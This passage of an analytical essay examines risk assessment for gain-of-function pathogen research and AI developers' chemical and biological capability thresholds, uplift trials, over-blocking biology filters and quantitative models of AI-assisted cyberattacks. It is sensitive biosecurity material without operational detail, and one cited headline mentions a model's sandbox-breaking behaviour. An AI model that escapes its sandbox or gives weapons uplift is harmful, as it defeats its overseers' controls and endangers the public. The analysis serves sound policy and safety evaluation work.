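NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. Gryphon could not provide it, so it reported how much a modification raised the risk compared with the unmodified pathogen. If a modification leaves the chance of infection unchanged, doubles the chance that an outbreak escapes local control, and multiplies the deaths by five, the risk is 1 × 2 × 5 = 10 times as high. This ratio is the same whether staff make a certain mistake once in 100 procedures or once in 10,000, because the error rate is the same for both pathogens and cancels out.

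DHS's normalised results for bioterrorism had the same attraction and drawback. NSABB (2016) praised the accident analysis in a working group's draft report but objected to the lack of a firm baseline, pointing out that even a tenfold increase might not matter if the baseline was tiny, while a small increase might matter if it was high. It also thought a twofold difference was probably within the data's uncertainty.

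The choice of baseline also affected the results. In its draft summaries, Gryphon compared modified strains with a notorious natural one, reasoning that the government must find that strain's level of risk acceptable because it allowed research on it. Most modifications looked minor by comparison. NSABB noted that a milder comparison strain would have made the same experiments look worse. Gryphon then learned that people today have more immunity to the notorious strain than it had assumed, and a different strain became the riskiest natural one. This changed the relative risks of the modified strains, even though the strains themselves were the same.

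Casagrande agreed that the relative figures were hard to use without a shared standard, and thought that much of the dispute over this research was about what baseline risk is acceptable. He asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on modified strains while still funding work on natural strains that were more dangerous. Both supporters and opponents of the research could use this question, since one answer is to restrict work on natural strains as well.

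Few outsiders could check the work in detail. Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had less than a month to comment on a draft of about a thousand pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) discussed only the accident chapter.

Much of the missing information about accidents can be obtained. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year on laboratory safety research and creating a national database of accidents and near misses, like the one airlines use. Observers could watch laboratory staff at work and count their mistakes, but no comparable programme could measure how often a scientist will decide to start an epidemic.

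### Judging misuse

To assess the risk of deliberate acts against a laboratory, Gryphon began with past cases of theft, sabotage and violence, and asked who had carried them out and why. It compared these people's abilities with the security that regulations require, drawing on published work and on interviews with security, intelligence and police specialists. It kept only the scenarios in which an attacker could plausibly succeed. The most probable attackers were insiders, or outsiders working with them. Outsiders on their own had little chance, provided that the required security worked. That is a large proviso, because interviews are a poor substitute for the mock attacks that nuclear sites use to test their security.

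Gryphon then matched each scenario with a similar accident and used the same outbreak models. It assumed that the attacker had infected 1 or 10 people, rather than estimating the chance of an initial infection. NSABB observed that the analysis gave no indication of how likely this was, "since there is no way to make such an estimate." The result is a conditional risk, as at the nuclear weapons sites, and the choice of 1 or 10 people works like the attack budget in an attacker–defender model.

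Gryphon nevertheless found a clever way to compare misuse with accidents. A laboratory monitors the health of its workers and can isolate them, so an infected worker is fairly unlikely to start an outbreak. A member of the public who has been infected secretly is much more likely to do so. The two dangers are equal when

frequency of secret infections × P(outbreak from each) = frequency of worker infections × P(outbreak from each)

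Suppose accidents infect a worker once every two years, and a secret infection is 50 times as likely as an accidental one to start an outbreak. One secret infection every 100 years would then be as dangerous as all the accidents together. Gryphon's own figure for this break-even rate was one every 50 to 200 years.

It concluded that misuse deserves as much consideration as accidents, given how often incidents of misuse had happened. This conclusion is less well supported than the accident calculation. Those incidents included thefts of stored virus, infected animals and contaminated equipment, and a thief does not necessarily infect anyone. If only one theft in ten led to an infection, a theft would have to happen every 5 to 20 years for thefts to cause infections as often as accidents. The historical record is also too short to settle the matter. If secret infections happened once every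 100 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 40 years would be 67 percent, and if they happened once every 400 years, it would be 90 percent.

### Published methods

A person who wants to cause harm may not need to enter a laboratory if a journal has published the method. Gryphon assessed this danger only qualitatively, asking whether a result could help someone cause harm, whether scientists had already published a way to achieve it, how simple that way was, and which groups had the skill and motive to use it. If a usable method was in print, Gryphon counted the risk as already realised, with none remaining. It concluded that little risk remained in one of the two fields it studied and significant risk in the other, although practical obstacles held back research there.

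Gryphon's method is the right test for an editor deciding whether to print one more paper, but it is a poor measure of public safety because it assigns the least risk to a field that has already published everything. At a symposium in March 2016, several participants objected that the remaining risk looked low only because so much had been published over the previous decade. The danger from old papers can also grow. The microbiologist David Relman told the 2014 symposium that the number of people able to recreate a virus from its published sequence would keep rising. A paper that only a few experts could use when it appeared may be usable by many more people ten years later, and Gryphon's method would not register the change.

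NSABB also raised an objection that applied to the whole study. Gryphon had described the benefits of the research in words, without estimating the chance of achieving any of them. Its accident results were ratios and its misuse results were mostly judgements, so nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits to find out whether an experiment was worth doing.

### The break-even probability

The break-even probability can sometimes show whether a precaution is worth its cost without an estimate of the likelihood. For a precaution that costs C a year and removes a fraction r of the likelihood of a disaster that would cost L, it is

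p* = C / (r × L)

A precaution that costs $50 million a year and halves the likelihood of a $1 trillion disaster breaks even if the disaster's likelihood without it is $50 million / (0.5 × $1 trillion), or 1 in 10,000 a year. That is about a 1 percent chance per century, and many people who would refuse to estimate the likelihood of a man-made pandemic would say it is higher than that.

The calculation cannot settle the decision when the plausible likelihoods lie on both sides of the break-even probability. The result also depends on other inputs that can be hard to estimate, as the table shows for the same $50 million.

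| Cost of the disaster | Cut in its likelihood | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 billion | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 trillion | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |

Tests can give some idea of how much a precaution reduces the risk from accidents. For example, engineers can measure how much a better mask reduces a worker's exposure. It is harder to estimate how much a precaution reduces the risk of misuse, because a dangerous person who fails a background check at one laboratory may get a job at another.

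The calculation also makes it easy to justify one precaution after another. A second measure that halves the remaining likelihood prevents only half as much harm as the first, so it is worthwhile only if the original likelihood was above 1 in 5,000. The tenth such measure is worthwhile only if the original likelihood was above about 1 in 20. An official who assesses every proposal using the original likelihood, ignoring the precautions already in place, will approve far too many.

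When the precaution is a ban on research, C has to include the value of the vaccines and knowledge that the research would have produced, which Gryphon could not quantify. If those benefits are worth $5 billion a year instead of $50 million, the break-even probability for a measure that halves the likelihood of a $1 trillion disaster rises to 1 in 100.

NSABB's draft considered several other rules for when evidence about probabilities is poor. Under one, called maximin, officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. NSABB thought strict use of maximin would be very cautious, because almost any technology could conceivably end badly. Under a precautionary approach, officials would take reasonable measures against any risk that some scientific evidence shows could occur. They could start without a probability, but NSABB counts a measure as reasonable only if it is proportional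 to the risk, so they would still need a rough idea of how large the risk is.

### Levels of concern

Two years after Gryphon finished, a committee of the National Academies did without likelihood altogether. The Defense Department had asked it how worried to be about synthetic biology, which includes the design and modification of organisms. Its answer, the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), judged what a hostile person could do with the technology on four factors:

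- how usable the technology is
- how well the product would work as a weapon
- what skills and resources an attacker would need
- how far the authorities could prevent or limit the harm

The committee ranked the capabilities on these factors by judgement, without multiplying anything. Suppose one capability is within reach of a student but makes a poor weapon, and another would make a devastating weapon but needs a large team of experts. The two clearly differ on these factors, but a committee could rank either one first, much as two Norwegian security teams could combine the same three ratings differently.

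None of the four factors covers whether anyone wants to attack. The third covers only what attackers would need. The committee called its result a level of concern. It was not a risk assessment in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, because the committee did not estimate how likely each scenario was. *New report proposes framework to identify vulnerabilities posed by synthetic biology*, a press release on the interim version, more accurately described the work as a search for vulnerabilities.

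The framework is most useful when circumstances change. The committee suggested using it to find the bottlenecks whose removal would raise the level of concern. In the example, the second capability would become far more worrying if a student could do the expert team's work, perhaps with the help of an AI model. Officials could watch for that change without estimating how many people would exploit it.

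It is less useful for deciding whether to restrict research. According to Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018), the committee chose not to weigh benefits against risks, partly because it did not want to curtail legitimate work. That is understandable, but a funding agency has to weigh the two for every proposal it receives.

### Risks and threats

How officials describe a danger can affect what they do about it. Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, distinguish between governing this research as a risk and governing it as a threat. Officials who see a risk think of a diffuse danger that may never materialise, and they manage it by weighing costs against benefits, usually with scientists in charge. Officials who see a threat think of an immediate danger and reach for exceptional measures such as bans. (This is not the threat in threat × vulnerability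 × consequence.)

According to Kelle and Dando, the United States treated the research as a risk for about twenty years. In 2007 NSABB proposed that scientists make the first assessment of whether their own work could be misused. The proposal's starting point was the "unfettered progress" of science. Later policies added reviews of the most worrying projects, but only four projects had been reviewed as of a 2025 count.

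Kelle and Dando also describe how the debate moved away from misuse when its likelihood could not be estimated. NSABB began its review of two controversial influenza papers with deliberate misuse, which was its job, but drifted towards accidents because judging misuse required information about people's intentions that was not always available. The shift was natural but poorly justified, since the lack of information did not make misuse any less likely. Gryphon's comparison of secret infections with accidents was valuable partly because it included misuse without an unsupported estimate of how often it happens.

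The COVID-19 pandemic drew politicians into the debate about research on dangerous pathogens. Some scientists told the US Senate in 2024 that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan and that scientists should no longer regulate themselves. Others disputed this, and Kelle and Dando think there is too little public information to decide.

Some precautions can be justified without deciding whether research has caused a pandemic. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that research caused one pandemic in the past 50 years, and a 90 percent chance that it caused none. That person should expect 0.1 research-related pandemics per 50 years, or a 1 in 500 chance each year. If a tenth of the danger comes from the laboratories that a precaution covers, their share is 1 in 5,000, which is still twice the break-even probability in the $50 million example. This argument works only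 for accidents, and it would not justify a ban that cost $5 billion a year.

### US policy in 2025 and 2026

A new federal policy on this research was due to take effect in May 2025. Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity specialist whom Kelle and Dando cite, was surprised that it dropped an earlier rule against creating pathogens very unlikely to arise naturally. Epstein argued that without that rule, a scientist could use the unquantifiable value of basic knowledge to justify any level of danger.

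That same month, President Trump, who had long held that COVID-19 came from the Wuhan laboratory, signed an executive order that took a much harder line. The order described unregulated gain-of-function research as a significant danger to American lives, ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind, and called for a new oversight system within 120 days, with audits and top-down enforcement. By the middle of 2025, NIH and the agriculture department had begun to carry it out. Kelle and Dando call this the shift from risk to threat, and attribute it to the arrival of powerful politicians and growing belief in a laboratory origin. In January 2026 they thought it was still unclear whether the shift would last, and cited news reports that some health officials were trying to minimize the restrictions.

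Their distinction explains the politics well, but it is less useful for deciding who was right, because calling something a threat does not make it more likely. A ban also does not remove the need to assess risk. The order applies to "dangerous" research, so somebody has to decide which experiments are dangerous enough and will face the same problem of baselines as Gryphon. If the definition covers only modified pathogens, the government may stop some experiments while funding riskier work on natural strains.

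Outsiders could judge these decisions more easily if they could see the reasoning. GAO's *High Risk Research* (February 2026) urged the health department to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of such projects. The department could explain what baseline it uses, and how it treats misuse when it has no estimate of the likelihood, without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

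## AI developers' capability thresholds for weapons misuse

The National Academies' committee on synthetic biology wanted officials to watch several bottlenecks, including expertise, since most people who might want a biological weapon don't know how to make one. AI companies now test whether their models could supply that knowledge, and several have committed to adding safeguards if the models could.

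A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer commits to strengthening its safeguards. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the idea partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks for carrying them out.

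### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic thinks a shortage of experts limits their development, so under its September 2026 description, a model reaches CB-2 when it could functionally replace those experts.

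OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set similar thresholds. It required safeguards before release for a model that could help novices make known weapons, and also during development for a model that could help experts make highly dangerous new weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

Anthropic tests each model without the filters it will add to the finished product, so the results show what a user could do if the filters failed. In September 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model has reached CB-1, but it had already assumed that earlier models had, and Opus 5.5 was about as capable as they were. The company has taken this kind of precaution since at least 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards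 because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025).

Assessing a model against these thresholds is mostly vulnerability analysis. Anthropic assumes a certain kind of user, much as a nuclear site's operators assume a certain attacker in their design basis threat, and asks what that user could do with the model. The operators can test their real guards and fences in a mock attack, but AI developers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they rely on substitutes such as exam questions, experts who probe the model for dangerous help, and harmless laboratory work.

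### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

These tests try to measure uplift, which is how much a tool adds to a person's ability to cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques.

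Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which had no safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training in laboratory safety and in using AI, but not in biology. The staff who graded their samples did not know who had used AI.

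The main question was how many people would finish the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate that outside forecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

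The AI group had one fewer success on the main question. This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, although anything from 0.74 to 2.6 was plausible. This estimate deserves some caution because they turned to the pooled analysis only after the main result proved uninformative, but it uses much more of the data than the main result does.

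Computer-based tests had suggested a larger benefit from AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI got over 17 percent of the answers right, compared with about 5 percent for novices with only the internet. The paper reports this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, and the accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high. The one exception was a test with long written answers about virology, on which AI made no real difference.

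Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often cannot tell when a model is wrong, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. A developer that tested its model only with exams would therefore probably overestimate how much the model helps a beginner do laboratory work.

The trial covers only models available by August 2025, and keeping such a trial up to date would be hard. This one took eight weeks to run, and the results appeared the following February. Anthropic alone released at least six models between July and November 2026. Newer models are much more capable, and people are getting more practice at using them, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. However, they supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so a real novice would face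 obstacles that the participants did not. The trial gives a company deciding about its next model reason to doubt the exam scores, but it would be a poor reason to remove safeguards.

### Uplift and the chance of an attack

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not show how likely an attack is, because uplift is only the change in an attempt's chance of success. Suppose a model raises that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000. The model adds 0.00004 successful attacks a year if there is one attempt every ten years, but 0.04, a thousand times as many, if there are 100 attempts a year. Researchers cannot tell from the trial which case applies, because they paid everyone in it to try. Gryphon's accident ratios had a similar limitation.

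A model might also lead to more attempts, because people who once thought such a weapon was beyond them may try if they have a capable assistant. Threat and vulnerability would then rise together, and an analyst who counted only the higher chance of success would underestimate the danger. Uplift probably matters most for persistent but poorly trained groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

Anthropic says that it blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This makes it harder to argue that nobody would try to use AI to develop such weapons. But "could support" doesn't tell us what the scientists intended, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or used another company's model.

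### The decisions about new weapons

Anthropic has found the CB-2 threshold harder to apply than CB-1. The thresholds are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised several times in 2026. Version 3.0, adopted in February, put less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the tests on the model Claude Mythos Preview.

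Version 3.3, which was in place by late May, changed the definition of CB-2. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people develop new weapons. It now has to be able to substitute for scarce, world-class expertise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called this a weakening because the new test is strictly harder to meet. He also doubted that expertise is the only important bottleneck. Several smaller obstacles can together stop an attacker, and a model that removed some of them would not cross the new threshold. Anthropic had described the change as a clarification when it released Opus 4.8, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for new weapons.

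In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such a model would probably have crossed the threshold as previously worded.

Anthropic offers each of these models in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Mythos is the same model with looser filters, available to organisations that apply and pass a check.

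In September, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2 because it had the same weaknesses as Mythos 5.1. Experts who tested it found that it struggled to come up with new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the right background did not notice.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes much of the evidence from the system card. Teams used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Graders gave none of their reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet the graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done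 the task within 16 hours without the model.

So the model greatly sped up work that was still not very good. Doing 15 days' work in about two might have counted as significant help under the old definition, but it does not under the new one, because an expert would have noticed that the plans were unlikely to work. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's verdict, which seems right by the company's current definition.

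Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its mind. This is a serious gap in a method whose main appeal is that developers can test for the danger. If the next model's reports score 4 out of 10, Anthropic could call that another modest improvement. Anthropic often compares a new model with the previous one, and a series of small improvements could produce a dangerous model without any one of them seeming decisive. The Norwegian security teams who combined three ratings by judgement had the same freedom, but they were not deciding whether to release their own product.

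Anthropic also treats uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. If it cannot be sure whether a model has crossed CB-1, it assumes that it has. At CB-2, it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold "with some uncertainty". The difference matters less in practice, because Anthropic still gave Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 expanded biology filters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same two judgments but got narrower filters, and it is weaker at this kind of research. The safeguards therefore seem to depend on Anthropic's overall assessment of the danger as well as on the thresholds.

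Testing for CB-2 also takes a lot of expert time. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted how much the decision depended on tests run with people. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May. For its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic used only automated tests, and reasoned that the model must be below CB-2 because more capable models were. This is sensible, but a mistake about the strongest model would carry over to the weaker ones. Haiku 5.5 also beat Mythos 5.1 on part of one test about RNA, so the ranking of models by capability is not perfect.

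### What a threshold leaves undecided

Thresholds have an advantage over a PRA in this field because a developer can test a model before anyone has misused it, without guessing what terrorists want. Committing to a threshold early also makes it somewhat harder to ignore a bad result when a profitable model is ready for release, although the change to CB-2 shows that a company can revise its own commitments. At nuclear reactors, a regulator defines the attacker that the owners must defeat, whereas Anthropic both writes its thresholds and decides whether its models have reached them.

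A threshold marks when a model needs more protection, but not how much it needs. Anthropic has used evidence about who might attack to decide how much protection to add. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and in explaining why, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably have active programmes to develop biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also described the catastrophic risk from known weapons, with its safeguards in place, as "low but not negligible". This phrase expresses likelihood in words, and Sherman Kent's colleagues might have disagreed widely about the odds it implied.

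The filters also block legitimate research, which the thresholds do not take into account. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but still barred fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). If Fable 5.1 blocked about as many as Fable 5 did after the August change, blocks have fallen to about 9 percent of their original level (0.15 × 0.6). When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, so a false alarm hinders researchers less than a refusal would.

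Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, users benefited without any loss of protection. The decision is harder when reducing false alarms means missing more dangerous requests. Suppose users ask a million biology questions a month, and ten are dangerous. A strict filter stops nine of the ten but blocks 100,000 honest questions, while a looser one stops eight and blocks 15,000. The strict filter blocks 85,000 more honest questions to stop one more dangerous request.

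If each lost answer costs $1 and an attack would cost $1 trillion, the strict filter is worth having when the extra request has more than about a 1 in 12 million chance of leading to an attack. If each lost answer costs $100, because some of the questions come from people developing vaccines, the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 118,000. Tests of the model can help estimate the request's actual probability of leading to an attack by measuring how much the answer would improve the user's chances, but they cannot measure how likely the user is to go through with one.

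## Numerical models of AI-assisted attacks

Tests of an AI model can show how much it would help an attacker, but not how many attackers there are or how often they try. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to estimate these numbers too, applying probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to the misuse of AI. They have made the most progress on cyberattacks, which are common. For biological attacks, they have mostly had to ask people what they expect.

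### Scenarios and estimates

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made the fullest case for such models. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide the work into scenario building, which traces the steps from a source of danger to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns those steps a likelihood and a severity. They argue that both are needed, since trade-offs can't be weighed without estimates and the full picture of the risk also requires scenarios.

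Suppose an AI company has written detailed accounts of a ransomware attack and of the sabotage of a power station, but can afford safeguards against only one. It can't tell from the accounts which to choose. Another company knows that its model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking puzzles. That figure is precise, but the company can't tell from it who would use the model against whom, or what the victims would lose.

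The argument about estimates seems right. The argument about scenarios is slightly too strong, because a break-even calculation can settle some trade-offs without an estimate.

Touzet and colleagues also studied five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can offer few such guarantees, because a model's inner workings develop through training and are not designed part by part. For now, they would have to rely more on probabilities than those industries do.

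### Banded risk levels

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of PRA for every kind of harm from an AI system, including accidents. A team of assessors fills in a spreadsheet, working through a long list of features such as the system's ability to plan, its knowledge of biology and its access to the internet. For each feature, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They then write scenarios as chains of steps, reasoning forwards from the feature and backwards from the harm.

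To estimate how likely a scenario is, the team breaks it up, for example like this:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Tests of the model help with the first and third factors. The second is the likelihood of an attack, which is no easier to estimate after the split. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for a band instead of a number. They provide nine bands for likelihood, most of them covering a factor of ten, and six for severity. A table turns each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Part of it looks like this:

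| Likelihood | 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Assessors who cannot choose between 1 in 200 and 1 in 800 can still agree on a level, but the same level can cover very different risks. Level 8 includes both a 1 in 10 chance of 40,000 deaths (4,000 expected deaths) and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 500 million deaths (500,000 expected deaths). An official who could address only one of these risks would need more information than the level to choose between them.

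If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the team records the highest estimate that someone can justify. The final report card shows only the highest level for each group of features, so a system with twenty scenarios at level 6 looks the same as a system with one, although a separate table counts them. These rules are sensible for a warning system, because averaging could hide the worst scenario, but less suitable for cost-benefit analysis, since estimates that lean high will justify too much spending.

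### From the number of attackers to the expected harm

SaferAI's own models produce a figure in dollars. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected damage per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

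They estimated the four factors first for attackers without useful AI and then for attackers with it. To find the chance of success, they used a standard catalogue of hackers' methods to divide each attack into stages, then multiplied the chances of getting through each stage.

In an invented example, criminal groups attack small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They get into the network 20 percent of the time, spread through it in 25 percent of those cases, and lock the files in 40 percent of the cases that remain. An attack therefore succeeds 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2 percent of the time. AI helps the groups write more convincing emails, which raises their chance of getting in to 30 percent and their chance of success to 3 percent. It also saves them time, attracts new groups and helps them pick richer victims.

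| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $81 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the damage quadruples because the increases multiply (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 4.05).

The number of groups is probably the least certain input. With AI, each group does an average of $270,000 of damage a year, so 200 groups would do $54 million and 2,000 groups would do $540 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and prevents half the damage is worth buying if there are more than about 370 groups. An analyst who knows only that the number is between 200 and 2,000 would need to find out whether it is above 370 before deciding.

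### Where SaferAI's numbers came from

Murray and colleagues based the figures without AI on past incidents, reports from security companies and expert review. For the figures with AI, they had to connect a model's test results to what criminals could do with it. They took two public sets of hacking tasks, ranked them by difficulty, and asked experts to imagine an AI model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts then estimated how often attackers with that model would get through this stage. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, the experts also considered whether AI would let existing attackers do more and whether it would bring in less skilled ones.

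Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds.

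Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

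The models showed that the AI available in October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it lowered the risk. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Another seems to be a side effect of how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the models use this formula:

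average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the number of attackers without AI is most likely 200 but could be anywhere from 100 to 2,000. The average, which counts the most likely value four times, is (100 + 4 × 200 + 2,000) / 6, or about 483. A simulated expert then estimates that AI would raise the number to 250, give or take 100. The average becomes (150 + 4 × 250 + 350) / 6 = 250. It falls by almost half, even though the most likely number rises, because the maximum drops from 2,000 to 350.

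Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they published partly so that experts could see where they disagree. They left out how defenders would respond to the new attacks, and they assumed that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards. A developer therefore cannot use the models as they stand to estimate how much its safeguards reduce risk, although Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for that effect.

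### Bayesian networks and thresholds

SaferAI's models are a simple kind of Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depends on the quantities pointing to it. When an analyst learns the value of one quantity, they can update the probabilities of the others.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, proposed using such networks to decide when an AI model has become too dangerous. They objected that developers' capability thresholds are mostly yes-or-no and rely on vague words such as "meaningful". OpenAI's 2023 draft did include a numerical measure, suggesting that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity at key hacking tasks, but the company later removed it.

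A small invented network illustrates the proposal. A company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model can write scam emails as well as an expert. The chance that criminals use the model to steal more than $1 billion in a year is 20 percent if it can and 2 percent if it can't. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 7.4 percent. The company has promised to add safeguards if this chance exceeds 10 percent, so it doesn't have to add them yet.

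The model then passes a test that 80 percent of expert-level models would pass, but only 10 percent of the others. The chance that it writes as well as an expert rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77 percent

and the chance of the $1 billion theft rises to about 16 percent, so the company has to act.

Unlike a cut-off, this method uses weak evidence as well as decisive results. The company can measure how its model does on the test, but the 20 percent is a judgement. If the right figure were 10 percent, passing the test would raise the chance of the theft only to about 8 percent, and the company would not have to add any safeguards.

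Jackson and colleagues would combine such judgements with data by treating an expert's opinion as a number of observed cases. If an expert puts the chance of success at 20 percent, with the confidence of someone who has seen ten cases, that opinion counts as two successes in ten. If the next 30 real cases include three successes, the estimate becomes (2 + 3) / (10 + 30) = 12.5 percent. If there are no real cases, the estimate stays at 20 percent, however elaborate the network is.

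### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

There have been almost no real biological attacks, so researchers have asked people to estimate the final probability directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance. The wording seems to cover accidents as well as attacks.

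The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent assuming AI models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. This increase would move the risk from level 6 to level 7 on Wisakanto and colleagues' scale. Leading models now far outperform expert virologists on this kind of test, so at least part of the assumption has come true.

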